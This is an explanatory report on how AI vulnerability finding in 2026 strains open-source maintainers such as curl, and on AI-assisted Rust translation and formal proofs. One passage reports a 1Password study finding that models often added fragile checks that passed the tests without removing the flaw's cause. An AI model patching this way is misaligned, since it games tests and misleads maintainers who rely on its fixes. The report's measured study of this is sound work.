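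Early access is most useful for finding flaws that cheaper models miss. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Defenders benefit from that interval only if they find a flaw, release a fix and get it installed before attackers have an equally good model. Organisations with large security teams could start at once, but Stenberg signed an agreement for access to Mythos, waited for weeks and received only a report.

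### More than 100,000 flaws in a year

The public catalogue gained more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck counted 93,450 flaws on 9 November, so either the total grew very quickly that month or the two counts use slightly different methods.

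Glasswing's open-source search directly accounts for little of this. The 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic are about 0.5% of VulnCheck's count. If AI caused most of the surge, the rest must have come from companies searching their own products and from the many researchers who use other tools. Curl's experience fits that explanation. In May, it was receiving security reports at twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in *The pressure* (Willison, 2026). By the autumn, all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI in some way.

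The catalogue also leaves out much of what AI finds. Anthropic had reported 5,087 suspected flaws to open-source maintainers by 2 November, but only 230 CVE records had come from its findings. Some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing it, and others decide it is an ordinary bug.

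## From a reported flaw to a released fix

A reported flaw remains exploitable until a maintainer releases a fix. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the curl project gets from one to the other. Reports arrive privately, and someone on a seven-person security team usually replies within an hour. The team then runs any test code that came with the report and questions the reporter to work out whether the problem is real and whether it affects security. This usually occupies several people and takes anything from a few hours to several days. A busy project also has to check whether somebody has already reported the same flaw. The curl team dismisses most reports at this stage and moves ordinary bugs to the public bug tracker.

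If the flaw is real, the team and the reporter agree on its severity and write a first patch. In 2025, developers put the fix for a low or medium flaw into the public code at once, without mentioning security, so that it was well tested by the next release. They held back the fix for a high or critical flaw until about 48 hours before the release, to give attackers less time to study it. They could not hold it back longer because curl's testing system works only on public code.

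About a week before the release, the team privately warns the groups that package curl for open-source operating systems. On release day it publishes the flaw, its CVE number and the fixed version. Releases normally come every eight weeks, so the fix for a non-urgent flaw can wait that long even if it took an afternoon to write.

AI can shorten some of these steps, such as reproducing a flaw or drafting a patch. A maintainer still has to judge whether odd behaviour is a vulnerability and whether the fix could break other people's programs.

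### Maintainers' workload

In September 2025 curl received three or four security reports a week. By May 2026 it was receiving more than one a day, and during one stretch in October 2026 about ten a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Ten a day is about twenty times the September 2025 rate. If each report took three hours of work in total, an invented but modest figure, ten a day would occupy more than five people full-time.

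The reports had also become harder to dismiss. Early in 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reported flaws because the payments attracted worthless AI-written submissions. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), which summarises a post by Stenberg, says the number of reports doubled again after curl returned to its old reporting platform in March, but about 15–16% were now real vulnerabilities. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg from April: "Less slop but lots of reports. Many of them really good." Another 43% or so of the year's reports described ordinary bugs, so more than half led to some work on the code.

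Stenberg's informal poll found the same trend at dozens of other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Django, a framework for building websites.

The curl team has repeatedly tried to slow the flow of vulnerability reports and code changes. It accepted no vulnerability reports in July and postponed its next release by two weeks, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss*. The October release fixed 24 flaws. Stenberg also prepared updates for three older versions, which required 55 separate patches, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*. Later that month the project limited each contributor to two open code changes at a time. More people were submitting changes written with AI, and Stenberg suspected that some did not understand what they had submitted.

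Maintainers can still welcome a large number of AI findings. Engineers at AISLE, the company that had tested small open models on Anthropic's findings, spent about a year searching curl with their own AI tools. Their work led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found in curl. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, reports "nothing but positive experiences" and credits accurate findings backed by skilled people. The reports added to the maintainers' work, but AISLE's employees also did some of that work by writing several dozen of curl's code changes.

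### How many of Glasswing's findings have maintainers fixed?

Anthropic's search of open-source projects has produced the most detailed public record of what happens after AI finds a flaw. The record contains two different counts of fixes. The company's dashboard shows how many reported flaws maintainers have patched, as far as Anthropic knows. Its ledger lists individual findings, each with a status such as "disclosed" or "fixed".

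| Date in 2026 | Reported to maintainers | Projects | Patched, on the dashboard | Marked fixed, in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 281 | 97 | 27 |
| 8 September | – | – | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 680 | 629 | 217 |

VulnCheck bases its criticism on the ledger, where in November it counted 217 findings marked fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported, a fix rate of 4.3%. Using the dashboard's count of 629 patches instead gives 12.4%. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, also compares the 217 with all 37,966 suspected flaws. That comparison is weak evidence about maintainers, since nobody had told them about most of those flaws.

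The ledger's "fixed" label is a poor guide to how many patches maintainers released. The ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November, a figure VulnCheck emphasizes, while the dashboard gained 208 patches over about the same period. VulnCheck suspects that a bug in the ledger inflates the number of findings marked "disclosed", which might explain part of the gap.

Even 12.4% is hard to interpret, because many reports were new. Suppose a project receives 100 reports a month and patches each one exactly three months later. After six months it has received 600 reports and patched 300, so its fix rate is 50% even though every report eventually gets a patch. If 500 reports arrive in the sixth month instead of 100, the rate falls to 30%. New reports lowered the ledger's fix rate in a similar way, since 63% of the November entries were less than two months old.

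The May reports are a fairer test, since maintainers had more than five months to deal with them. Anthropic has not published how many of those 1,596 reports now have patches. Even if all 629 patches belonged to that group, which is very unlikely, they would cover only 39% of it. Most of the May reports probably still had no known patch in November. A better measure would follow all the reports sent in a given month and record how many remained open after 30, 90 and 180 days, as Qualys does for installing patches.

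Changes in record-keeping also affect the fix rate. In November, Anthropic found that many reported findings were duplicates of its own earlier ones and stopped counting them. This made the total reported lower than in October, which raised the fix rate independently of any new patches. The record also omits the partners' private fixes and any that open-source maintainers make without telling Anthropic.

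The dashboard is more useful for showing where findings are held up, which is often before they reach a maintainer. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 findings that had been through such a review. Some of the rest were duplicates, and the company says others had not been sent because of limited capacity. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 findings without an independent check. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports, and at least 3,006 of those had no known patch.

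Anthropic had not replied to Poireault's question about VulnCheck's criticism when the article appeared on 11 November. In May, the company had already attributed slow progress to people's limited capacity to check flaws, report them, and design and deploy patches. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) adds that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 suspected flaws by October. OSS Scanner therefore sends unchecked findings to projects that ask for them. VulnCheck objects that this moves the checking to maintainers. The maintainers volunteer for it, but Stenberg may reconsider curl's participation if the findings stay as minor as the first batch.

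Careful checking before a report may improve the fix rate. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search that tests every finding and includes evidence with the report. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings in 15 projects. The search averaged eight findings per project, close to Anthropic's 7.5. But Cornelißen is describing a service he founded, and its fix rate may be high because the projects are easier to fix or the reports are older.

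### Duplicate reports and embargoes

In April and May 2026, developers on a public security mailing list debated whether embargoes still make sense for flaws found with AI. One of them, Jacob Bachmeyer, argued that a model will give similar results to anyone who asks a similar question, so maintainers should treat such flaws as already public. Clemens Lang of the software company Red Hat had seen separate groups report the same flaw during an embargo.

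Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that people report "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba more than once. Samba is free software that lets Linux and Windows computers share files. Invalid reports all seemed to be wrong in different ways, so a duplicate report may be a sign that the flaw is real. In the same discussion, Greg KH (2026), who helps lead Linux kernel development, said duplicates were arriving within the few days it takes to get a fix into the code.

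Bagnall's rough estimate that a third of Samba's reported bugs had more than one reporter is higher than the rates of up to about 20% in earlier studies of duplicates in public products, but it is one developer's estimate for one project. Those studies are a closer comparison than RAND's finding that outsiders disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile of zero-days within a year. RAND's figure is a yearly rate for exploits that one secretive group had chosen to keep, whereas Bagnall's covers reported bugs over no fixed period. Samba's reporters were also all examining the same program, many probably with similar models, and all chose to tell the maintainers. The two figures therefore don't show that rediscovery has become six times as common.

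For an embargo, what matters is how many duplicates appear before the fix. Suppose that a second party finds a third of flaws within 90 days, and that the risk is the same every day. The chance that someone else finds a particular flaw during an embargo of $T$ days is then

$$P(T) = 1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{T/90}.$$

In this example, the chance that someone else finds the flaw during the embargo is 33% for a 90-day embargo and 3% for a seven-day one. The actual first-week risk is probably higher, because duplicate discoveries tend to cluster. The figures still suggest that maintainers could respond by shortening embargoes instead of abandoning them.

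One reason to keep some secrecy, according to Bagnall, is that language models make it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement, so it is more important that everyone can install the fix at the same moment. Advance warning helps people who have to plan their upgrades much more than people whose software updates automatically. Some of Bagnall's colleagues are in both positions, because planning upgrades to a cloud system seems to be their full-time job, while their own workstations update curl automatically.

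Since 26 October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public and kept only high and critical ones private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) says the flood of reports was the only reason for the change. The team hopes outsiders will help assess reports and check fixes before a release, instead of looking for gaps only afterwards. Stenberg admits that attackers get slightly more time to exploit the flaws and calls this unfortunate but unavoidable.

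The new policy covers nearly all of curl's flaws, since only two of the about eighty that the project confirmed in the five years to 2025 were above medium severity. It also gives up less secrecy than it seems to, because the project was already putting fixes for minor flaws into its public code weeks before release, where an attacker could use a model to search ordinary-looking changes for security fixes. By mid-November people had submitted more than 50 public reports, and 18 confirmed flaws were waiting for the next release, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*.

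Serious flaws in curl are rare enough that the private route remains manageable. In May, Stenberg wrote that the most recent high-severity flaw dated from October 2023. By November, however, Anthropic had found and reported a new one, so the project joined OSS Scanner.

### Can AI write the patches?

If a shortage of people limits how quickly flaws are fixed, an obvious remedy is to let AI write the fixes too, but it is difficult to know whether a fix is right. Developers can easily rerun the input that triggered the flaw and run the project's existing tests. It is harder to check that no other route leads to the same mistake and that the program otherwise behaves as before. Suppose a program copies a file name into too small a space in three different places, but a report describes only one. A patch that checks the length there will pass every available test and leave the other two vulnerable.

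The AI systems in DARPA's 2025 contest patched most of the flaws they found, but the organisers judged patches mainly with automated tests.

*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet from the password manager company 1Password, set a stricter standard. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and caused no unwanted change in the program. The study gave ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 six recent, serious and complex flaws in real software. In some trials the model had a single attempt, while in others it could revise its patch after feedback from a checking tool, or explore the code freely. The researchers also varied the wording of the request and the accuracy and completeness of the accompanying information.

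Both models had a low success rate. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a fragile check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. Sometimes they fixed the flaw but subtly changed what the program did. Before starting in May 2026, the researchers expected the models to fail or create new flaws more than 30% of the time, and the results were worse than that.

Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated systems are currently more likely to cause new problems or hide existing ones than to fix known flaws. The study supports this broad claim only weakly, because it covers six deliberately difficult flaws and some of its prompts contained poor information. It is better evidence that a patch can pass the tests and still be unsafe to release.

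Maintainers' experience is more mixed. Stenberg reports that some of the patches Anthropic sent curl in November were almost exactly right, but that more often someone had to analyse the long report and write the fix. Within two weeks, the curl team had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems in the batch.

An unreliable draft can still save time if a skilled person checks it. Let $w$ be the time a maintainer needs to write a patch, $r$ the time needed to judge an AI draft, and $q$ the share of drafts that are correct. Using drafts means always spending $r$ and writing the patch anyway when the draft is wrong, so it saves time if

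$$r + (1-q)w < w, \quad \text{or} \quad r < qw.$$

If a maintainer needs four hours to write a patch and one to judge a draft, drafts save time once more than a quarter of them are correct. A system that released drafts of that quality without review could ship wrong patches almost three quarters of the time. The time saving also depends on the maintainer recognising bad patches, and the most dangerous ones are those that look right.

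### Microsoft and other companies with paid staff

Microsoft shows how much faster a company can fix flaws when it has enough engineers. Its July 2026 update fixed 622 flaws, a record at the time, and in October it fixed more than 1,400. Oracle, which makes business software and databases, patched 1,449 flaws in its July update, compared with 309 a year earlier, according to The Next Web.

These companies employ the people who write the code and can order them to work on security. They also find many of the flaws themselves. Google itself found most of the flaws it fixed in one recent Chrome update, so no outside reporter had to convince the company that those flaws were real. Staff at these companies also have full access to the code and the test machines when they reproduce a flaw.

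Paid staff matter more here than whether the code is public. Firefox is open source, and Mozilla's employees fixed 423 security flaws in it in April. Maintainers of 680 open-source projects had released 629 known patches for Anthropic's findings after more than five months. The comparison with Microsoft is loose, because those maintainers were also handling reports from other people, and neither total shows how serious the flaws were. When Microsoft releases a record number of fixes in a month, its customers' engineers also have more work, because they have to install them all.

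### Strain on the public flaw catalogues

The US National Vulnerability Database recorded 45,207 flaws between January and 27 July 2026, about 217 a day. VulnCheck had counted 93,450 published CVEs by 9 November. If the two sources count the same entries, the rate more than doubled after 27 July, to about 460 a day.

Issuing a CVE number is quick, and many large projects, including curl, can assign numbers to their own flaws. The slower step is at NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database, where staff add details such as a severity score and the affected versions. Many organisations' scanning tools use these details to decide which machines need a patch. NIST had already fallen far behind in early 2024, when thousands of entries went without this analysis, and the number of flaws published each year has since more than doubled. When an entry lacks these details, each organisation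 has to work out for itself whether the flaw matters.

The records are also spread across several catalogues. By November, Anthropic's findings had received 503 advisories on GitHub, more than twice the number of CVE records they had received. A finding may have both an advisory and a CVE record, but an organisation that watches only the CVE list would miss some findings. VulnCheck counted almost twice as many CVEs from Anthropic as the company did, partly by searching advisories and the Linux kernel's record of changes.

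Maintainers cannot reduce the load by ignoring trivial flaws, because the CVE programme has an appeals process. If curl refuses to assign a CVE number to a real vulnerability, someone else can. Stenberg complains that AI models now find strange combinations of settings that no real program is likely to use. The team has begun to classify more of these as ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities. Each one that does receive a CVE gives every organisation that tracks curl another item to deal with, even if the flaw could never have affected them.

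## Rewriting and proving software with AI

When developers fix flaws one at a time, somebody has to find each flaw, write a patch and get it installed. Searching cannot guarantee that none are left. CSET points out that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether some path through it leads to an exploitable state. Developers can avoid this limit by accepting only programs that an automated checker can show to be free of a certain kind of flaw. The checker will also reject some harmless programs, which programmers then have to rewrite, but this approach eliminates every flaw of that kind, including those that nobody would have found.

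Memory-safe programming languages do this for memory-safety flaws. Formal verification, a machine-checked proof that code meets a stated specification, can do it for any mistake that someone can define precisely, but takes far more work.

### What a memory-safe language rules out

Java and Python are memory-safe because they manage memory automatically while a program runs, which slows it somewhat. Rust does most of the checking earlier, in the compiler, so it is fast enough for operating systems and firmware. The compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that might use memory after releasing it, or release it twice. It often cannot determine whether a program will read past the end of a list, so it adds a check that stops the program if that happens. The crash is still a problem, but the attacker cannot read or overwrite the neighbouring memory.

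Wallach (2026) says in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* that memory safety would have stopped Heartbleed. Memory safety does not address processor flaws such as Spectre. A program written in a memory-safe language can also misread a file and make a bad security decision as a result. Log4Shell was a flaw in a library written in Java, which is memory-safe. Compilers also do not detect factory-default passwords.

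Rust also makes an exception for blocks of code that programmers mark as "unsafe", where they can do things the compiler cannot check, such as controlling hardware or calling a library written in C. About 4% of the Rust code in Google's Android operating system is in such blocks, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). In 2025 Google found a memory-safety flaw in some of that code shortly before releasing it. Android's memory allocator, which surrounds large pieces of memory with forbidden zones, would have turned an attack into a crash.

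### Android's falling share of memory-safety flaws

Google began moving new Android code to memory-safe languages around 2019 and left most of the old C and C++ in place.

| Year | Memory-safety flaws in Android | Share of all Android flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 35% |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% |
| 2025 | – | below 20% |

The 2019 count comes from The Hacker News (2025), and the 2024 projection comes from Google (2024). The share of memory-safety flaws fell partly because other flaws became more common; the figures imply an increase from about 70 in 2019 to 114 in 2024. But the number of memory-safety flaws also fell by 84%, and the total roughly halved, from about 290 to 150.

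It may seem odd that the number fell so far when most of the code was still unsafe. The reason is that flaws are concentrated in new code. People gradually find and fix the flaws in old code, so if developers stop adding more, the number declines by itself. At the average lifetime of four years, a project that adds 100 memory-safety flaws a year contains about 400. If safer languages cut the additions to 20 a year, the number left after $t$ years is

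$$N(t) = 80 + 320\,e^{-t/4}.$$

After four years about 200 flaws remain, although nobody has rewritten the old code. Google calculates that five-year-old code has 3.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code if flaws last as long on average as Alexopoulos and colleagues found, and 7.4 times fewer if they last only as long as those in Android and Chromium.

These lifetimes are based on flaws that people found with the tools of the time. AI has since found flaws that survived in heavily tested code for more than a decade. If attackers can do the same, old code is less safe than Google's calculation suggests, and leaving it alone is riskier.

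Google reports a larger difference between the languages. Android has about five million lines of Rust, in which developers have found one potential memory-safety flaw, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for its C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. With only one flaw found, the true rate for Rust could plausibly be five times higher. The Rust code is also young, so some of its flaws have probably not been found yet. Even if the true rate were ten times higher, Rust would still have hundreds of times fewer memory-safety flaws per line than C and C++.

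Writing safer code in Rust did not slow Android's developers down. They roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and spend about 25% less time reviewing Rust code. Some of the difference may come from which developers choose Rust and what they use it for, though Google compared changes of similar size from overlapping groups of engineers.

### Translating old code

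Wallach cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of the old code by hand would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. Wallach manages TRACTOR, a DARPA programme that aims to automate the translation of C into Rust. According to DARPA's *TRACTOR* page, the goal is code of the quality and style a skilled Rust developer would produce. Six teams began work in June 2025.

The goal includes style because C can easily be translated into Rust without becoming much safer. An older tool, c2rust, converts C to Rust mechanically, but it marks the result as unsafe, so the compiler checks little more than it did before. To produce safe Rust, a translator has to work out things that C leaves unstated, such as how long a list is and which function should free its memory.

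Early attempts to rewrite software with language models were slow and expensive. *Translating C to Rust* (Larson, 2025) describes a system that translated a compression library of about 3,000 lines in 15 hours for about $2,500. The Rust version passed its tests but ran between 1.5 and 3.7 times slower.

Systems from 2026 handle more code. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that all its translations compiled and that they passed 91.7% of tests. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) translated six interpreters (programs that run other programs), each 6,000 to 23,000 lines long. All six translations passed every test supplied with the originals, after one to 11 brief human interventions each.

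*IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) reports the results of one TRACTOR team, at Intel, on 80 small C projects that DARPA's evaluators chose for their difficult uses of memory. With test results as feedback during translation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 75 translations that passed all their tests, and GPT-5.4 produced 70. Without that feedback, they produced 73 and 63.

Their tool also translated a much larger program without using that program's tests: about 112,000 lines of libgit2, a library for managing versions of code, along with an example program that uses it. The result compiled and contained no unsafe blocks, but several commands crashed immediately. The model had left some file-handling functions empty, which did not stop the code from compiling. A developer working with an AI assistant then spent eight hours and $6.50 on repairs. After that, the program completed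 its official benchmark without crashing, and one complex command gave the same output as the original.

The largest example is Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs that was written in Zig, another language that leaves memory management to the programmer. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes using up to 64 copies of a Claude model at once to translate 535,496 lines in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000. Sumner, who created Bun and works for Anthropic, estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. The new version passed the full test suite on every platform. Anthropic says individual developers at the company migrated ten code packages, of tens to hundreds of thousands of lines, in one month.

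| Project | Approximate cost per line |
|---|---|
| Rewriting by hand (industry estimate) | $1,000 |
| Compression library, 2025 | $0.83 |
| Bun, 2026 | $0.31 |
| libgit2, 2026, before repairs | $0.02 |

The AI cost figures leave out most of the human time, and the cheapest translation did not work at first. Still, the cost of producing the code has fallen so far that it is no longer the main obstacle.

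The harder problem is showing that the new program does what the old one did. Bun had an unusually good test suite, with more than a million checks, but the translation still introduced 19 known faults. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Rust removed a line from the released version because the line was inside a check meant only for testing.

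Many old C libraries have few tests, but AI can help write more. Intel's researchers asked Claude Mythos Preview to write tests for 68 small libraries. The tests exercised 88% of the code's branches on average and cost about $13 per library. When the translator received these tests as feedback, they helped it as much as tests written by experts. But tests based on the old program's behaviour also preserve its mistakes, including any security flaws.

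Bun also shows that a quick translation can leave a lot of code unchecked. Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and estimated that developers could remove about 9,300 of them. Most of the rest connect to C and C++ libraries that Bun will keep using. The translation still had some immediate benefits. For example, one old bug could make Bun write past the end of a list, but in the Rust version the same bug stops the program.

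### The Great Refactor

In August 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed doing this for the open-source software that everyone depends on. *The Great Refactor* (2025) calls for a non-profit organisation to translate 100 million lines of code into Rust before 2030, for about $100 million over five years. It would start with widely used libraries that have few maintainers, especially those that read files or handle network traffic. Wallach would also start with code that reads complex file formats, because it handles data directly from untrusted sources. When people write such code by hand in C or C++, it is arguably the source of 80% of published flaws.

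The proposal estimates savings of about $2 billion. It assumes that 70% of flaws are memory-safety flaws, that each costs $3,000 to fix, and that attackers exploit 0.5% of them at a cost of $4.8 million each. The expected saving per memory-safety flaw is then

$$\$3{,}000 + 0.005 \times \$4{,}800{,}000 = \$27{,}000.$$

The savings would reach $2 billion only if the 100 million lines contained about 106,000 flaws of all kinds, or roughly one per 1,000 lines, which is close to Google's figure for Android's C and C++. But the highest estimate of reported flaws in OpenBSD was 33 per million lines, and at that density the savings would be about $62 million, less than the project costs. The $2 billion figure could also be far too low, since a single exploited flaw can cause thousands of break-ins. It is a rough guess, and the choice of libraries matters more than the number of lines.

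The institute acknowledges that attackers would shift to other weaknesses and that many organisations would be slow to install the new versions. Maintainers would also have to accept a replacement for code they know well, sometimes in a language they don't know. Bun's owner could simply decide to switch, but a volunteer who already gets ten security reports a day may not want to take on 100,000 lines of unfamiliar Rust, even if the code is good.

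### What a proof covers

Formal verification starts with a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what a program should do. Someone then constructs a proof that the code always meets the specification, and a small, trusted program checks every step of the proof. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs somebody tries, a proof covers every possible input.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small central part of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group that built it, says the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The original proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. Design, documentation, programming and verification took about 25 person-years, including the research to invent the methods.

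The proof shows that seL4's C code behaves exactly as specified. It originally left out the assembly code and the 1,200 lines that start the system, and it assumed that the hardware works correctly. Heiser (2026), one of the project's leaders, calls seL4 "bug-free in a strong sense (subject to assumptions)". seL4 now runs in security- and safety-critical systems.

Those assumptions leave room for attacks. A program's use of memory changes the contents of the processor's cache, and another program can detect the change by timing its own work. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) explains that ordinary memory protection does not prevent this, so researchers are working on proofs of separate protection against timing leaks.

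A specification can also be wrong or incomplete. If it only requires a login function to accept every correct password, a function that accepts any password meets it. A security proof for WPA2, the standard that protects most Wi-Fi networks, had a similar gap. The proof covered the exchange in which a device and a network agree on a key, and it was correct, but it did not model when the device installs the key. In 2017 Vanhoef and Piessens showed in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that an attacker could make a device install the same key twice, which weakened the encryption.

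Verified software can also be insecure because of its settings or specification. A verified kernel correctly enforces whatever access rules its owner chooses, including a rule that gives every program access to everything. A pump controller with fully verified software would still accept a stranger's commands if its specification allowed anyone who connects to control it.

### AI and the cost of proofs

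Writing proofs by hand was the main reason for seL4's cost, and AI has made this step much cheaper. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, the security company Galois found that Anthropic's coding tool could complete many difficult steps but needed an expert to guide the whole project. Specialised systems from 2019 to early 2026 proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems they attempted in Coq, a widely used proof checker. On a set of theorems from seL4, the best system listed in March 2026 proved 77.6%, compared with 40.3% for an older tool without AI, according to *Automated Theorem Proving on seL4* on the benchmark-tracking site Wizwand.

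In newer results, AI completes nearly all the proofs for some projects. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) describes two studies that used Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. In one, a system verified 128 of 129 functions in a set of data structures. In the other, the best combination of model and method solved more than 80% of 849 proof tasks from eight verified Rust projects.

In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave a Claude Opus 4.7 agent one theorem at a time and let it choose its own approach. If the proof checker rejected an attempt, the agent saw the error and could try again, up to 30 times. Other checks stopped it from adding assumptions or changing the theorem. The agent proved all 4,257 theorems in the core of Iris, a mathematical framework for reasoning about programs whose tasks share memory, and all 217 theorems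 about parts of Rust's standard library that contain unsafe code. The Rust proofs help cover code whose safety the compiler can't fully check.

Iris has been public for years, so the model may have seen many of the original human proofs in training. The agent also proved all 72 theorems in a test set that nobody had yet moved to Lean, another proof checker. That makes simple copying less likely, although Coq versions existed. The larger limit is that experts had already written the theorems and arranged them in a workable order, so the experiment shows that AI can supply the proofs but provides much less evidence about whether it can decide what to prove.

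In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had a coding agent write 77,700 lines of new security software in SPARK, a language built for verification. The software included encryption methods and the protocol that protects web traffic. A person supervised the agent but wrote none of the code. A proof tool confirmed all 49,280 conditions it generated from the code and its specifications. Supervision took between a twentieth and a fortieth of the effort of verifying the code by hand, but the proofs missed several critical defects.

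At that ratio, seL4's 25 person-years would shrink to 8 to 15 months. This estimate is optimistic, because many conditions in SPARK are small, such as showing that a number cannot become too large to store, while seL4's proof covers the kernel's full behaviour.

As proofs become easier to produce, the specification remains the main difficulty. *Pre-QED* (2026) notes that some recent systems take their specifications from the test programs that projects already use for fuzzing. This is quick, but each test program covers only one way of using a library. The paper proposes having AI read a library's code and documentation and describe every permitted use. If the AI misunderstands the documentation, the library may be unsafe even though the proof is sound. People therefore have to review the specification, which is much shorter than the code. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*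 also expects more advanced AI to remove many, but not all, of the practical barriers to verification.

### Flaws in AI-written code

AI also adds flaws, because it writes a growing share of new software. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad et al., 2021) tested GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in 89 situations where a programmer could easily make a security mistake. About 40% of the 1,689 programs Copilot produced were vulnerable, but the test had no human comparison group. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce et al., 2022) compared 58 students who wrote a small C program with or without an AI assistant. The assistant's suggestions were often flawed, but so was the students' own code, and those with the assistant introduced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without.

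Veracode, which sells tools for testing code, ran a much larger comparison for its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*. It gave more than 100 models 80 tasks that they could complete either safely or unsafely, and scanned the results with its own analyser. The prompts did not mention security. The models chose an unsafe way 45% of the time. Newer and larger models wrote working code more often, but their code was no more secure. An update that October found that OpenAI's GPT-5 passed about 70% of the security tests, while most rivals' recent models stayed at roughly 50–60%.

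The researchers chose tasks where mistakes are likely, so these percentages don't measure the share of real programs with flaws. They also come from single attempts, without review, by models much weaker than those of late 2026. GPT-5's score suggests that models that reason before answering do better, but one company's benchmark is weak evidence for a general trend.

Current practice relies on checking the code after a model writes it. In the Bun project, at least two separate copies of Claude reviewed every change without seeing the author's reasoning. One mistake they caught would have released the same memory twice, in code that compiled and looked plausible. After the merge, the team completed 11 rounds of AI security review. Automated tests then ran Bun's file-reading code 100 billion times, which led to about 15 further fixes.

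Bun's 19 known faults amount to about one per 28,000 lines of the original. That is a good result for 11 days' work, but the count covers regressions, most of which were not security flaws. Translation is also easier than writing new software, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Most projects do not record which lines a model wrote, so nobody can yet reliably count AI-written flaws across the industry. The published flaws traced to AI are therefore a minimum.

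Less careful users may do worse. The curl project already receives changes from people who don't seem to understand the code they submit, and many small companies have nobody to review what a model writes.

### Additions, removals and old equipment

Whether software becomes safer overall depends on how fast people remove flaws and how fast they add them. The earlier model of AI searching held the number of new flaws a year fixed, but AI also changes how much code people write. Let $C$ be the amount of new code a year and $d$ the number of flaws per unit of code that survive review. With $r$ again the yearly rate of removal, the number of flaws $N$ changes at the rate

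$$\frac{dN}{dt} = Cd - rN.$$

A company that writes a million lines of code a year containing 100 flaws, and removes existing flaws at a rate of 25% a year, again settles at 400 flaws. If AI halves the number of flaws per line, doubles the removal rate, and lets the company write four times as much code, the company adds 200 flaws a year instead of 100. It still settles at 400, because the extra code offsets the gains from safer code and faster removal.

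Memory-safe languages and proofs reduce $d$, sometimes almost to zero for one class of flaw. Using AI to search for flaws raises $r$. Before language models, Alexopoulos and colleagues found no evidence that developers were adding significantly fewer flaws over time, so a lasting fall in $d$ would be a change.

The equation describes the newest version of a program, which may be very different from the version in use. A laptop may receive a rewritten library within days, but a controller in a pumping station may never receive it, because the manufacturer has stopped issuing updates or the device cannot run the new code. If controllers last 20 years and utilities replace a twentieth of them each year, half of today's controllers will still be running ten years after a perfect replacement goes on sale.

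## Protecting operators whom fixes do not reach

A better controller or a rewritten library protects only the people who install it. Murphy and Stone's *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (August 2025) discusses "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. It argues that AI will expose these organisations to many more attacks before it does much to defend them.

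In their account, neglecting security was often a reasonable gamble while most poorly defended organisations escaped attack, and managers had no reason to raise the budget after a year without a break-in. A UK government survey found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing updates within two weeks. It also found that 40% used two-factor login, which requires proof of identity in addition to a password, and that 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

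AI makes attacks cheaper, which increases the risk to operators whom fixes do not reach. Murphy and Stone add that AI may weaken deterrence. Investigators identify attackers partly from human habits, such as their working hours and the code they reuse. An AI agent can work around the clock and write new code each time, so more attackers may expect to avoid being caught.

Their main example of a trailing-edge organisation is Equifax, a large credit-reporting company. In March 2017 Equifax learned of a serious flaw in software it used to build websites, and staff patched most of its systems within days. They missed one old application because the company relied on employees to remember which software each system ran. Attackers got in through that application in May. By the time Equifax noticed, on 30 July, they had taken records on about 148 million Americans. An internal audit years earlier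 had recommended an accurate inventory and automated patching, but the company had not acted on it.

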